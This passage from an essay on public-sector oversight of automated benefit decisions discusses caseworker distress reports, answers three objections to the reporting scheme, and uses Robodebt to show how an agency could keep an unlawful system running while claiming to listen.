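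Group exercises could also make distress reports less independent. One student would have put sustainability first when working alone, but the group settled on shared concerns such as privacy. Caseworkers who discussed the missed-appointment rule together might later file similar reports because they had persuaded one another. The office should therefore collect individual reports before each exercise, and the desk should rely on the sampled files to decide whether the group is right.

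### Three objections

The office could be accused of using its caseworkers' suffering as an instrument. The criticism would be fair if an employer learned from its staff's ratings but left them to carry out the same decisions. It would be worse still to keep people in a distressing role because their distress was informative. The office should remove the constraint as soon as it can, even if it then receives fewer reports. In the example, it did so by letting caseworkers reject the recommendations themselves. Filing a report also serves the caseworker's own aim, since she wants the woman in hospital to get her money. But it takes time and may remind her of an upsetting case, so the form should be short and optional, and the office should offer her confidential support whether or not she fills it in.

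Another objection is that staff will file reports out of self-interest. A caseworker might exaggerate because she fears the software will replace her, or report her own careless decision to avoid punishment for it. The design limits what she could gain, because a report leads only to a check of the files, and the rule stays if they are in order. Three colleagues who conspired could trigger a review of 50 sound cases and waste about 17 hours of the desk's time. To stop them from doing this every month, the desk could refuse to reopen a type of case it has just cleared unless a report gives a new reason. The desk should not try to judge motives, because a self-interested report can still be correct. Pilots, for example, report real hazards to NASA partly to protect their licences.

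The hardest objection to answer is that a reporting system lets an organisation keep a harmful AI system running by claiming to listen. The minister responsible for Robodebt, for example, responded to one warning by fixing some practical problems but kept the income averaging. A benefits office could answer every report on time, improve the wording of its letters, and still suspend the benefits of people in hospital. Its reporting system might even reassure a regulator who would otherwise have investigated.

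The 14-day rule helps a little, because the office would lose its power to suspend people if it ignored a report. But it could still meet the deadline with an empty answer, so the outside body would need the power to reject an answer and extend the stop. That body should judge the office by the share of randomly sampled suspensions that were wrongful, not by the number of reports it received or the tone of its replies. If a system has no lawful basis, as with Robodebt's averaging, the agency should switch it off without waiting for three caseworkers to report that it troubles them.
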